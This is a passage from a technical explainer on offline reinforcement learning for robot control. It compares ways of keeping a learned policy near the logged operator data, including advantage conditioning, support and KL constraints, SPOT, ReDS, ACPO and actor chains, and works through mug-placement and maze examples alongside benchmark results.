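so it is still the behaviour policy multiplied by a factor, as with a KL penalty or weighted cloning. Suppose operators place 10% of mugs in the centre, worth 1, 40% slightly off-centre, worth 0.8, and 50% at the edge, worth 0. The average is 0.42. With a threshold of zero, the first two placements count as positive and the edge as negative. The policy never uses the edge, but it chooses the centre only 20% of the time, because the operators' habits still decide between the two positive placements. An action they never took remains out of reach.

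With unlimited data, cloning only the positive actions would give exactly the same result. The benefit must therefore arise when data is limited, because a network that also learns from the negative actions is trained on many more images, objects and movements. Amin and colleagues similarly object that weighted cloning discards or gives almost no weight to much of the data.

In a comparison on folding T-shirts and shorts, with the same robot data for both methods, advantage conditioning completed far more garments per hour than weighted cloning, which reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly. Some of the difference may come from earlier training, because the weighted version started from a model that had been trained without advantage labels.

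The main results also go beyond offline learning. The robots practised, people labelled and sometimes corrected their attempts, and the researchers retrained the model on the enlarged log. With this new data, successes per hour more than doubled for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and failures fell by about half. In a separate test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up from two rounds of 600 attempts each, and then did so 97% of the time.

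Chance and human error can still enter through the labels. The advantage depends partly on what happened after the action, so a lucky step can be labelled positive. If a learner labelled single coin flips by their outcome, with a threshold of zero, the safe action would always be positive and the gamble would be positive half the time. The policy would then gamble a third of the time, which is better than half the time, as in the log, but not ideal. Amin and colleagues also label every human correction as positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. If the experts share a bad habit, the policy copies it.

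### Labels for speed, quality and mistakes

A later Physical Intelligence model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses more detailed labels. Each training episode has its duration, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a marker on any segment that contains a mistake. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes. In use, the model receives a quality score of 5, a label indicating no mistakes and a duration that only the fastest 15% of recorded episodes beat.

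Their laundry test comes close to isolating the effect of the labels. They ranked the recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on the full set, each with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as they added poorer recordings, but without labels those recordings could make the model worse. The poorer recordings therefore contained useful information that filtering would have discarded and that plain imitation could not separate from the mistakes.

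In a further comparison, removing either the labels or the recordings of earlier models made the general model worse on every task, including making espresso and building boxes. Those recordings vary widely in quality, and some came from models that had already improved through practice. The general model could therefore learn skills that the human operators lacked, as long as the labels marked which attempts to copy.

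The human ratings limit what this can achieve. If every operator folds the sleeves badly and the raters accept it, the bad fold gets a 5, and a policy asked for the highest quality reproduces it.

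## Changing how closely the policy must follow the data

Some remedies loosen the constraint that keeps the policy close to the logged data, rather than reweighting or relabelling the data to change what the policy imitates. Each then needs another way to stop the policy from exploiting the critic's errors, and a way to choose how much to loosen the constraint without testing policies on the real task.

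### Copying frequencies or staying within them

A distribution constraint requires the policy to choose actions about as often as the operators did. A support constraint only requires it to choose actions that they sometimes took. Suppose the operators put 5% of mugs in the middle of the shelf, worth 1, and 95% at the edge, worth 0, and the critic has both values right. These are the shares of mugs that the learned policy puts in the middle:

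| Constraint | Middle logged 5% of the time | Middle never logged |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, strength 0.5 | 28% | 0% |
| CQL's penalty, strength 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Support, threshold 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Support, threshold 10% | 0% | 0% |

A KL penalty lets the policy choose the middle action 95% of the time only if its strength falls to about 0.17, and it then restrains every other decision just as weakly. A support constraint lets the policy choose the middle action every time if the threshold is below 5%. Neither method can recover an action absent from the log.

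A support constraint protects the policy only from errors about excluded actions, because the policy still follows the critic completely among the permitted ones. If the log has 500 entries for an action that succeeds half the time, the estimated success rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With two entries, the standard error is about 35 points, and two lucky successes could lead the robot to always choose that action. A minimum number of entries, as in SPIBB, is therefore safer than a minimum share. An engineer can set this number without trials by deciding how much error to accept. For example, 100 entries give a standard error of at most 5 points. But counting works only when the same states recur, and camera images rarely repeat.

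### The supported Bellman update

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define a Bellman update whose maximum covers only actions that the behaviour policy π_b takes with a probability above a threshold ε:

$$\mathcal{T}_\epsilon Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a':\,\pi_b(a'|s')>\epsilon} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

In the earlier mug example, this update ignores the 8 for letting go, which the operators never did, and uses the 5 for lowering gently. The target for the previous step is then 4.5 instead of 7.2.

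The restriction has a cost when it excludes a good action. Let δ(ε) be the largest difference that it makes to a single update of the optimal values Q*. If Q*_ε denotes the best values attainable with supported actions only, then

$$\max_{s,a}\,\big|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*_\epsilon(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\delta(\epsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose an excluded placement is worth 0.1 more than the best permitted one. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0.09 and the bound is 0.9. If the robot places the mug only once per episode, the real loss is at most 0.1, but the bound is much larger because it allows for the same loss at every step.

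Lowering ε reduces this loss but allows actions that were recorded less often. The bound covers only the first effect. Wu and colleagues note that the fuller result they took it from also includes a term for the errors that build up in the critic's targets. An engineer therefore can't use the bound to find the best ε.

Their algorithm, SPOT, replaces the threshold with a penalty. It first trains a density model, which estimates how likely the operators were to take any given action. The actor then maximises

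$$Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda \ln \pi_b(\pi(s)\,|\,s)$$

on average over the logged states. This still favours common actions over rare ones, so it only approximates a support constraint. Applied to a choice between two actions, it makes the policy take the better one always or never. With the middle logged 10% of the time and worth 1 more than the edge, the policy uses the middle if λ is below 0.46. With letting go overvalued by 3 and a modelled probability of 0.1%, the policy avoids it if λ is above 0.43. No KL penalty handled both decisions well, and here a narrow range of λ does, but finding that range requires knowing how large the critic's errors are.

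### Data that vary more in some situations

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, argue that the main weakness of distribution constraints is that they are equally strong everywhere. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them bad. A good policy should copy the drivers closely at the red light and choose among their habits when merging. The paper calls such data heteroskedastic, a statistical term for variability that changes from place to place.

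To measure this, let D(s) be the distance between the learned and behaviour policies in state s, and μ(s) the state's share of the log. The paper defines differential concentrability as

$$C_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}}-\sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^2\right]$$

where s₁ and s₂ are two states drawn independently from those the learned policy visits. Take two states that each make up half the log and half the visits. If D is 2 in both, the measure is 0, however far the policy has moved from the operators. If D is 0.02 in one and 2 in the other, it is 1.62. Singh and colleagues prove that a larger value requires a stronger penalty for the same level of safety, and that a stronger penalty lowers the limit on improvement.

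"Offline RL with Realistic Datasets: Heteroskedasticity and Support Constraints" uses a grid maze with narrow corridors and wide rooms to illustrate the problem with keeping the policy equally close to the data everywhere. The recorded moves mostly lead towards the goal in the corridors but go in many directions in the rooms. Policies trained with CQL and a weighted-cloning method got stuck in the rooms. With weaker constraints, these policies hit the corridor walls. The paper's own method, ReDS, reached the goal 80% of the time.

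ReDS changes which values CQL lowers. Ordinary CQL pushes up the values of all recorded actions, including the bad ones. To counter this, ReDS trains a second model to imitate the worst of the common actions by cloning recorded actions with weight exp(−A/τ), where A is the advantage and τ is a setting. It then splits the downward push equally between the policy's actions and this model's actions.

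In the example with the middle logged 5% of the time, suppose the second model produces only edge placements. With an equal split, the two pushes cancel when the policy uses the middle 10% of the time, because half of 10% is 5%. Under CQL they cancel at 5%, so ReDS doubles how often the policy can use the middle before the penalty takes effect. A true support constraint would allow 100%, but that would require giving the second model 95% of the push, leaving only 5% to keep the policy away from unrecorded actions. Singh and colleagues describe the equal split as arbitrary.

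They tested ReDS on new versions of the AntMaze logs and on robot tasks with camera images. In the noisy maze logs, the randomness of the recorded actions differs between regions, while in the biased ones the operators favour particular routes. The second column gives the standard deviation of the policy's distance from the data across states, a practical substitute for C_diff:

| Dataset | Variation between states | CQL | ReDS |
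|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 18 | 55 | 73 |
| Large maze, noisy | 18 | 42 | 53 |
| Medium maze, biased | 9 | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, biased | 9 | 50 | 45 |
| Pick and place | 48.7 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Bin sorting, easy | 7.9 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 59.6 | 6.1 | 23.1 |

ReDS helped where the variation was large and made little difference elsewhere. The two bin-sorting logs are the best evidence for this explanation, since they come from the same robot and the same kind of task. ReDS also beat CQL overall on ten Atari games with logs from two or five different players. ReDS brought no clear gain where the operators' fault was a consistent preference for certain routes.

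### Whether support constraints help in practice

Earlier work found that well-tuned distribution constraints often did well on D4RL and that support constraints seemed unnecessary. Singh and colleagues reply that D4RL's logs come from policies that are about equally random everywhere, so a uniform constraint suits those logs. Their measure of how much the randomness varies is only 2 on the standard AntMaze logs.

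Their own results complicate this reply. Two older methods that also aim to impose support constraints, BEAR and EDAC, scored 0 on all four new maze logs, so permitting rare actions is not enough. ReDS also averaged 91.7 on six standard walking and running datasets, compared with 87.3 for CQL, although the explanation predicts no benefit there.

Support constraints look better in a later comparison. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 85.9 for SPOT on nine D4RL walking and running datasets, against 75.3 for TD3+BC. Both methods build on TD3 and differ mainly in the penalty, though tuning could explain part of the gap. SPOT averaged 60 on the mazes, against 64 for IQL, and scored 0 on two simulated kitchen tasks, where IQL averaged 49. The form of the constraint evidently matters,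 but which form works best depends on the task.

ReDS doesn't solve the problem of how to choose a strength offline. Singh and colleagues kept the settings that CQL uses on similar D4RL tasks, which required no new trials. But they used the simulator to pick the best version of each policy from its training run, because they knew of no effective way to do this from logged data.

### Letting training choose the constraint

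Han and colleagues treat cloning, KL penalties and support constraints as points on one scale. Their method, ACPO, has the solution

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_b(a)^{\lambda/\alpha}\, e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

where α is a fixed temperature that controls how random the policy is, and λ sets how much the logged frequencies count. With α at 0.5 and the middle logged 5% of the time and worth 1 more than the edge, the results are:

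| λ | Type of constraint | Middle chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support | 88% |
| 0.25 | Between support and KL | 63% |
| 0.5 | KL | 28% |
| 1 | Between KL and cloning | 2% |

At λ = 0, how often the operators chose each option has no influence on the policy, which falls short of 100% only because of its built-in randomness. Above λ = α, the policy exaggerates the operators' habits, and at λ = 1 it uses the middle less often than they did.

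ACPO trains its actor by weighted cloning of recorded actions, so an unrecorded action receives no weight, however high its estimated value. This limits the harm from critic errors. But the critic's targets use actions sampled from the actor, and the actor network can still produce actions between or beyond the recorded ones. At the support end of the scale, each weight also includes a factor of 1/π_b. If a fault creates a false action in 0.1% of the entries for a situation, this factor multiplies the weight of each false entry by 1,000, before the advantage is applied. Dividing out how often operators chose each action therefore makes the policy more sensitive to rare false records.

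Training adjusts λ with the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\;\lambda - \eta\,(\overline{\ln \pi_b} - \epsilon)\big)$$

The barred term is the average log-density of the policy's actions under a model of the operators, ε is the lowest acceptable average, and η is a small step size. If the policy drifts towards actions the operators seldom took, the average falls below ε and λ rises. In the experiments, λ often rose early in training and then fell. Han and colleagues attribute the fall to better value estimates. But the rule measures only how typical the policy's actions are, so λ would also fall if the critic were wrong but favoured typical actions.

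When all versions used the same critic updates, the adaptive version did better on six datasets than versions with λ fixed at a support, KL or cloning value. ACPO averaged 89.2 on the nine walking and running datasets. The researchers also used NeoRL2, seven tasks inspired by industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, in which data are limited and effects can be delayed. There ACPO averaged 73.2, TD3+BC 64.1, cloning 62.1 and CQL 56.7. The recorded behaviour averaged 60.9, so CQL, though strong on standard benchmarks, did worse than the people or programs it learned from.

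Even when λ is learned, someone must still choose ε. Han and colleagues used −5 for Hopper, −0.7 for Walker2d and −0.2 for HalfCheetah. Log-density depends on the number of motors and the scale of their commands, so a value chosen for one robot can't simply be reused on another. The constraint also depends on the density model. On two Walker2d datasets, a more flexible model led to worse policies than a normal distribution did, because it gave too high a probability to actions that were not in the data.

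### Relaxing the penalty near familiar actions

ACPO uses one λ for all states. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, vary the strength from one action to another. They train a network to give a score M(s, a) near 1 to state-action pairs like those in the log, and near 0 to unfamiliar ones. In its simplest form, CQL's penalty strength then becomes

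$$\alpha(s,a) = (1-M(s,a))\,\alpha_0$$

An action with a score of 0.95 gets 5% of the maximum penalty strength α₀, and one with a score of 0.2 gets 80%. Most scores were so high during training that this formula left the penalty too weak, so the researchers reshaped the formula using the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the log.

The method keeps the penalty strong where extrapolation error is likely. It assumes that the critic is reliable for familiar actions, but this assumption fails when the log is misleading. In the earlier hospital example, both choices would look familiar, so the penalty would almost vanish and the policy would follow the confounded critic. The log supplies the mean and standard deviation, but not the right value of α₀ or how steeply the penalty should rise.

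### Moving the anchor

A penalty for departing from the recorded actions keeps pulling the policy back towards them, however long training lasts. *SelfBC* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes penalising distance from a moving average of earlier learned policies. This average starts from a policy trained with an ordinary constraint and slowly follows the learned policy.

In the placement example from earlier, the operators were off by 2 in each coordinate, and with equal weights on value and imitation the policy was still off by 1. If the reference moves to the policy's new position after each round, the error falls to 0.5, then 0.25, and is about 0.002 after ten rounds in all. But if the critic wrongly placed the best spot at 5, the same process would take the policy there. A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up. The speed of the reference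 and the length of training replace the penalty strength as the settings someone must choose.

Choi and colleagues take a fixed number of steps by training a chain of actors with the same critic. The first actor stays close to the recorded actions, each later one stays close to the actor before it, and only the last one runs on the robot. They treat the weight on value in TD3+BC as a total and divide it equally among the actors. In the placement example, a single step with w = 4 leaves 20% of the operators' error, while four steps with w = 1 leave about 6%. With a total of 0.4, one step leaves 71% and four steps leave 68%, so dividing a small total makes little difference.

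The experiments on nine D4RL datasets follow a similar pattern, with budgets given here as the equivalent TD3+BC constant:

| Total budget | TD3+BC | Chain of four actors |
|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 3) | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Intermediate (3 to 20) | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Large (20 to 80) | 19.3 | 41.4 |

For anyone who can choose the budget, the chain's advantage is smaller than the 38-point gap at intermediate budgets. Choi and colleagues set the boundaries between budget ranges after seeing the results, and the intermediate range starts just above the best setting for TD3+BC. When each method is scored in its best range, the chain gets 79.9 and TD3+BC gets 66.6. That is still a clear gain, and the chain also works across a wider range of settings.

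Moving the anchor does not seem to be the cause. In a control experiment, each later actor stayed close to the first actor instead of the one before it. Moving the anchor helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and on average it scored 0.73 points lower than this control.

A better explanation may be that the chain uses different actors to choose the robot's actions and to supply the next actions for the critic's targets. TD3+BC uses the same actor for both. In the chain, the first actor supplies the next actions for the targets, and with four actors it takes only a quarter of the total step. When measured, it stayed closer to the recorded actions than TD3+BC's actor did, while the final actor moved further away. The critic could therefore learn from actions near the data while the robot followed a policy further from it. Choi and colleagues did not establish that the critic was more accurate,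 so this remains a hypothesis.

They also prove a lower bound on improvement for a fixed critic. If the critic's estimate of a policy's overall value is wrong by at most e for every policy in the chain, its errors can reduce the guaranteed improvement by at most 2e, however many steps there are. But the proof does not limit e, which may grow as the policies move away from the data. At large budgets, even the chain of four often failed. Chains built on IQL's critic gave mixed results, and on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah some deeper chains collapsed where a single step still worked well.

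The researchers also tried choosing the budget on two of the robots and using it on the third, with mixed success. A company with a similar robot and a simulator might start this way, but the method offers no way to choose the budget from the log.

### Keeping the critic out of the actor's training

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* completely separates proposing actions from choosing among them. The model that proposes actions is trained only to clone the log, and the critic picks the best of N proposals when the robot runs. After joint training from the same starting point, 31% of a weighted-cloning policy's actions and 17% of a TD3-style policy's actions fell outside a region that contained about 93% of a cloned policy's actions.

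Selection limits critic errors in a useful way, because an action's probability can't rise by more than a factor of N. In the earlier two-decision example, the operators put 10% of mugs in the middle, and the cloned model gave letting go a probability of 0.1%:

| Proposals | Places the mug in the middle | Lets go of the mug |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 2% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% |

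A KL penalty weak enough to put 86% of mugs in the middle made the robot let go 99% of the time. Selection differs because it uses only the order of the estimates, so overvaluing an action by 3 does no more harm than overvaluing it just enough to rank first. Under a KL penalty, the harm grows exponentially with the error.

On 30 simulated goal-reaching tasks, selection with an IQL critic succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 47.9% for an actor trained jointly with the same kind of critic. Even a basic Q-learning critic, without special protection against extrapolation error, reached about 61%.

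On a puzzle task, most of the improvement came from comparing several actions before acting, and much less came from keeping the critic out of the actor's training. The jointly trained policy solved 32% of puzzles with one proposal and 72% when the critic picked from four of its proposals. Using the separate cloned model raised the best result only to 78%, and the 72% and 78% results varied by 11 and 8 points.

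An engineer can change N without retraining either model, but can't determine the best value from the log. On a task with two cubes, the success rate rose from 5% with one proposal to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. The factor-of-N limit gives a rough guide. For example, if a cloned model gives dangerous actions a total probability of one in 100,000, 16 proposals can't raise it above 16 in 100,000. But that total is hard to know, because errors in the cloned model are hardest to detect for actions missing from the log.

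### What a few new trials add

None of these methods can determine whether an unrecorded action is good. In offline-to-online training, the policy collects new data after offline training and continues training on the enlarged log. Data from the robot's own mistakes can then correct the critic, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. But a single new entry has little influence among a million old ones, so the learner may need to sample new entries more often. Wu and colleagues report that SPOT did better than earlier methods when training continued online, which they attribute partly to its offline objective being close to an ordinary online one.

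New trials can also settle questions that a log leaves open. In the earlier example of a possibly falsified log, placing a mug in the middle of the shelf succeeds 75% of the time if the log is accurate and 25% if it is not, while placing it at the edge succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose the robot must place 1,000 mugs. It tries the middle 20 times, continues there if more than 10 succeed, and otherwise switches to the edge. On average, it places about 747 mugs successfully if the log is accurate and 494 if it is false, compared with 500 for a robot that always uses the edge.

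An expert's opinion can sometimes replace a trial. Besides adapting the penalty, Zhou and colleagues ask an expert whether the policy's action or the recorded one is better, and use the preferred action in training. They ask only about actions that resemble the data, since raising the value of an action unlike those in the data could mislead the critic. An action qualifies if its familiarity score is no more than n standard deviations below the log's mean, where n is a setting. In their tests, however, the expert was the critic of a stronger policy, trained with an algorithm that continues learning online. The tests therefore do not show how well the method works with human experts, who may share the operators' bad habits.

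Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training should have a different aim if the policy will later learn from new experience. Avoiding unfamiliar actions makes sense for a policy that nobody will update, but avoiding them completely can prevent later improvement in one that will go on learning. An action with a probability of 5% occurs once in 20 attempts on average, but one at 0.001% occurs once in 100,000, so a robot may never discover that the rarer action works. Ni and colleagues also cite evidence from language models that online training often changes how frequently a model shows existing behaviour instead of producing new behaviour.

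They call a policy that keeps such options open an adaptive prior. It must remember recent results, sometimes try uncertain actions, and change course when they fail. It can adapt by responding to recent history without retraining, planning before each action, temporarily changing its parameters, or training further online. One way to build such a policy is to train it on many versions of the environment that all fit the log. The robot in the 1,000-mug example behaves like this, since it keeps both explanations open until new results favour one. Ordinary offline-to-online training counts as adaptive in this sense only if the offline stage deliberately preserves the ability to explore.

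Ni and colleagues argue for their proposal but don't test an algorithm of their own. The proposal relies on feedback to limit critic error, so the first mistakes happen in the real world. A policy that tries an unfamiliar action on 1% of steps will do so at least once in about 10% of ten-step episodes and 63% of hundred-step ones. An engineer can calculate those rates before the robot moves, but can't calculate the harm from each attempt, because the log doesn't show what the unfamiliar action does.
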